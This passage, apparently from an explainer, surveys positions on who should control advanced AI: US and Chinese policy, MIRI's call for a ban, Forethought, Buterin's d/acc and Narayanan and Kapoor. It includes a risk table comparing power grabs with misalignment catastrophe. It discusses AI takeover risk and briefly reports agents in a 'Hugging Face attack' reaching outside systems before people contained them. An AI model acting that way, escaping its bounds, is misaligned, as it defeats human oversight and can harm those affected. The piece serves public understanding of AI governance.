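| Compute | Countries verify each other's data centres | The United States restricts China's access to chips |
| If something goes wrong | Constant contact, with destruction of data centres as a last resort | A reporting channel with no public definition of an incident |

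At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei suggested a path between the two columns. Countries would start with a rule they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add a global alert system and ways to verify each other's commitments. Kokotajlo expects a working deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a single treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact despite continued spying. The US-China dialogue could grow into something like that. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

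## Who favours which path, and what they assume

The American government wants the United States to win the AI race, while the Chinese government calls for several powers under common rules, though Trump and Xi can still agree on a channel for reporting incidents. Researchers, executives and campaigners divide along other lines, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI and whom to trust with it.

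### The American and Chinese governments

The US government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), links AI leadership to American "dominance across many domains". In September 2026, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

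On the website, winning is largely commercial and means a large ecosystem, standards that others adopt, and the economic and security benefits that follow. Several American companies could keep competing, so in AI the world would be unipolar among states and multipolar among companies. Washington doesn't want a global authority above them. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a worldwide framework and proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead.

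At home, the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, the vice president said in Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). On December 4 the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the White House, reported that companies had promised minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and an external auditor for their models (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*). Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president", according to Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026). People who fear a power grab see relying on one person as the danger.

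The administration is divided. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States in the lead, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

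In his keynote speech at the APEC CEO Summit (2026) on November 18, Xi called for "an equality-based and orderly multipolar world". He was describing relations between states in general. The next day, in his remarks to the APEC leaders (2026), he called AI an engine of growth and asked for a "nondiscriminatory" environment for technological cooperation, which fits China's objections to American chip controls.

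China's main proposal on AI is a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi announced it in Shanghai in July, in his keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference (2026), where he also called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, calls it a public good. The organisation could give poorer countries more of a say. It would also give China influence over the rules, and a country that is behind in AI has the most to gain from open access. A multipolar world of states would not spread power inside China, where the Communist Party has no rival.

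Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the White House is nearly alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and that even Xi does not share this position. That is a fair comparison of their speeches, but neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development.

### People who want the democracies to lead

Supporters of an American or democratic lead disagree about what to lead in. Leavy sees two ways to win: release the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both, and that China is already ahead in open models because people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Anthropic wants to protect its lead partly by keeping its models closed to Chinese companies, so it would oppose the open-weight half of Leavy's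 plan.

Amodei fears that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's argument incomplete because drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and military units to operate them. He would worry about a specific gap in ability, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, and he thinks a slightly better score on a general ranking is weak evidence of such a gap. But an intelligence explosion could open a gap in hacking ability without any new factories, so cyberattacks support Amodei's argument better than drones do.

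### People who want nobody to build superintelligence yet

MIRI thinks it hardly matters who develops superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead its thinking, make this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, a careful democracy that won the race would lose control just as a careless dictatorship would.

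*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that it should be illegal to own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. Many states would remain, but they would need something close to a single authority over AI research. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

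The idea has supporters outside MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, so it leaves open whether one power or several would do so.

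### People who fear concentrated power most

Forethought's researchers usually think alignment will more likely than not be solved, so they worry more about who will control the aligned systems. As a remedy, Davidson and Hadshar lean towards several regulated companies, while MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project between the United States and its allies.

They also put more weight than MIRI does on how good the future is if humanity survives. In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that improving a future in which people survive could matter at least as much as making survival more likely. Someone who accepts this has a reason to prevent rule by a small group, even if that somewhat reduces safety.

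### People who want power spread widely

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears both AI takeover and a monopoly on AI. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, so that people can protect themselves without relying on a powerful protector. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for words such as "defensive" and "decentralised".

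Buterin also wants a pause available as a fallback. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. Each signature would work for all the machines or none, so nobody could use this central control to switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running.

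*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises the scenario for letting the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. The criticism is fair if defenders can use AI nearly as good as the attacker's, but weaker if one developer keeps its best systems private during an intelligence explosion.

The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from a researcher at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds decentralised technology, looks for ways to make a world of many AI systems safe. One example it draws on is seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each program access only to what its task requires, so a hacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Personal AI assistants might also loosen multipolar traps by finding people with compatible aims, negotiating for their users and checking that everyone will keep a deal, at far less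 cost than lawyers and courts. The essay concedes that the risks of the two paths are hard to compare, and claims only that the multipolar path deserves more attention.

Open-source advocates want to share the models themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. Meta was also trying to weaken competitors that sold access to closed models. Publishing weights gives everyone the same model but leaves access to chips unequal.

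### People who doubt that anyone will dominate

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. They also argue that a very capable system gives its owner little power unless somebody connects it to important machinery and lets it act.

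They therefore oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers. Such restrictions are meant to prevent a takeover they consider unlikely, and would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks.

The Hugging Face attack counts against part of this view, because the agents reached outside systems without waiting for any organisation to adopt them. Slow adoption delays the economic benefits of AI much more reliably than it delays hacking. But people contained the attack with ordinary measures, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

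### The assumptions behind each position

Individuals vary, but the positions usually go with these assumptions:

| Position | Speed of progress | Alignment | Attack or defence | A lead of several months | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies should lead | Fast | Hard, but solvable with time | Better AI brings military superiority | Valuable, and can be extended | Democratic governments and their companies |
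| Nobody should build superintelligence yet | Possibly very fast | Nobody knows how to do it | No defence works against superintelligence | Worthless if the leader loses control | No developer; states only with inspections |
| Prevent concentrated power | Probably fast | More likely than not solvable | Favours whoever commands the most AI | Could become permanent control | No small group |
| Spread power | Possibly fast | Easier when many systems check each other | Defence can win with enough investment | Smaller if developers share | Individuals and many institutions |
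| Nobody will dominate | Slow to change society | Ordinary oversight can manage it | Defenders benefit from AI too | Temporary and of limited use | Existing institutions |

Every column except trust is a prediction about technology. Someone could agree with Amodei on every technical question and still reject his strategy because they don't trust the American government with a decisive lead.

### How changing one assumption moves people

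Suppose that one project would have a 20% chance of ending in a power grab if its AI is aligned, and that several projects would have a 5% chance. Suppose also that racing makes a catastrophe from misalignment one and a half times as likely with several projects. The total chance of either disaster is then:

| Chance of misalignment catastrophe with one project | Total risk with one project | Total risk with several |
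|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 19% |
| 24% | 39% | 39% |
| 40% | 52% | 62% |

Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10% should prefer several projects, and someone who puts it at 40% should prefer one. The dividing line is 24%, but it depends on other assumptions. It falls to about 14% if racing doubles the misalignment risk, and to just under 10% if a better-designed project has only a 10% chance of a power grab. If racing adds no risk, several projects are always better.

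If the chance of misalignment catastrophe is 90%, the total risk is 92% with one project, and failure is certain with several. The choice between them hardly matters, and trying to stop everyone is worthwhile even if it probably won't work. This is roughly MIRI's position. Reliable evidence that researchers had solved alignment would remove MIRI's main reason for a ban, but the question of who should control the resulting AI would remain.

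Narayanan and Kapoor differ from most of the others in how fast they expect AI to progress. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed AGI in a strong sense. Scott Alexander, who supports the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified US-China agreement, makes the opposite concession in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he writes "I'm wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

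People who want a democratic lead have to assume that AI will be powerful enough to outweigh factories, allies and energy, but controllable enough to stay in American hands. These assumptions are in tension, and Bauschard sees them as a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Someone who rejects the first assumption moves towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and someone who rejects the second moves towards MIRI's.

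Buterin's crucial assumption is that defence can keep up with attack. If anyone with a downloaded model could design a pandemic faster than vaccines and air filters could stop it, open models would be too dangerous, and somebody would have to control access to them. His emergency pause would partly address this by giving defenders a year or two to catch up.

### What surveys have asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. It asked some of them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. 73% said the possibility of authoritarian rulers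 using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Researchers were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer to asking who should be in control. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 82% agreed that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, but about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems. "Publicly owned" could mean one government's project or a worldwide trust, so the answer doesn't show whether respondents favour one actor or several.

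In nine Twitter polls, Buterin asked people to choose between a monopoly on powerful AI, held by a company, a government or an international body, and a ten-year delay for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay every time. His followers are probably warier of central authority than the general public, and the polls did not include the option of many developers moving at full speed.

In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people might fail to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. All of these surveys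 predate 2026, and progress since then has probably changed some answers about speed.

### People and organisations that changed their minds

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but then became convinced that it would be dangerous by default. For many years MIRI's researchers worked on the mathematics of alignment. In January 2024 MIRI announced that this work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and moved its main effort to persuading governments and the public that development of advanced AI should stop.

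In 2024, Amodei urged democracies to scale up quickly, but in 2026 he asked them to use part of their lead to slow down. Davidson and MacAskill have each become less sure of the arrangement they prefer.

Zuckerberg became more cautious about sharing as Meta aimed for more powerful systems. In July 2025, a year after he defended open source, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released. He may also have had commercial reasons, because giving away a model makes less sense for a company that expects to lead.

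When OpenAI launched in 2015, co-founder Elon Musk argued for spreading power, saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. The company's 2018 charter makes a nearly opposite commitment. If another careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping.
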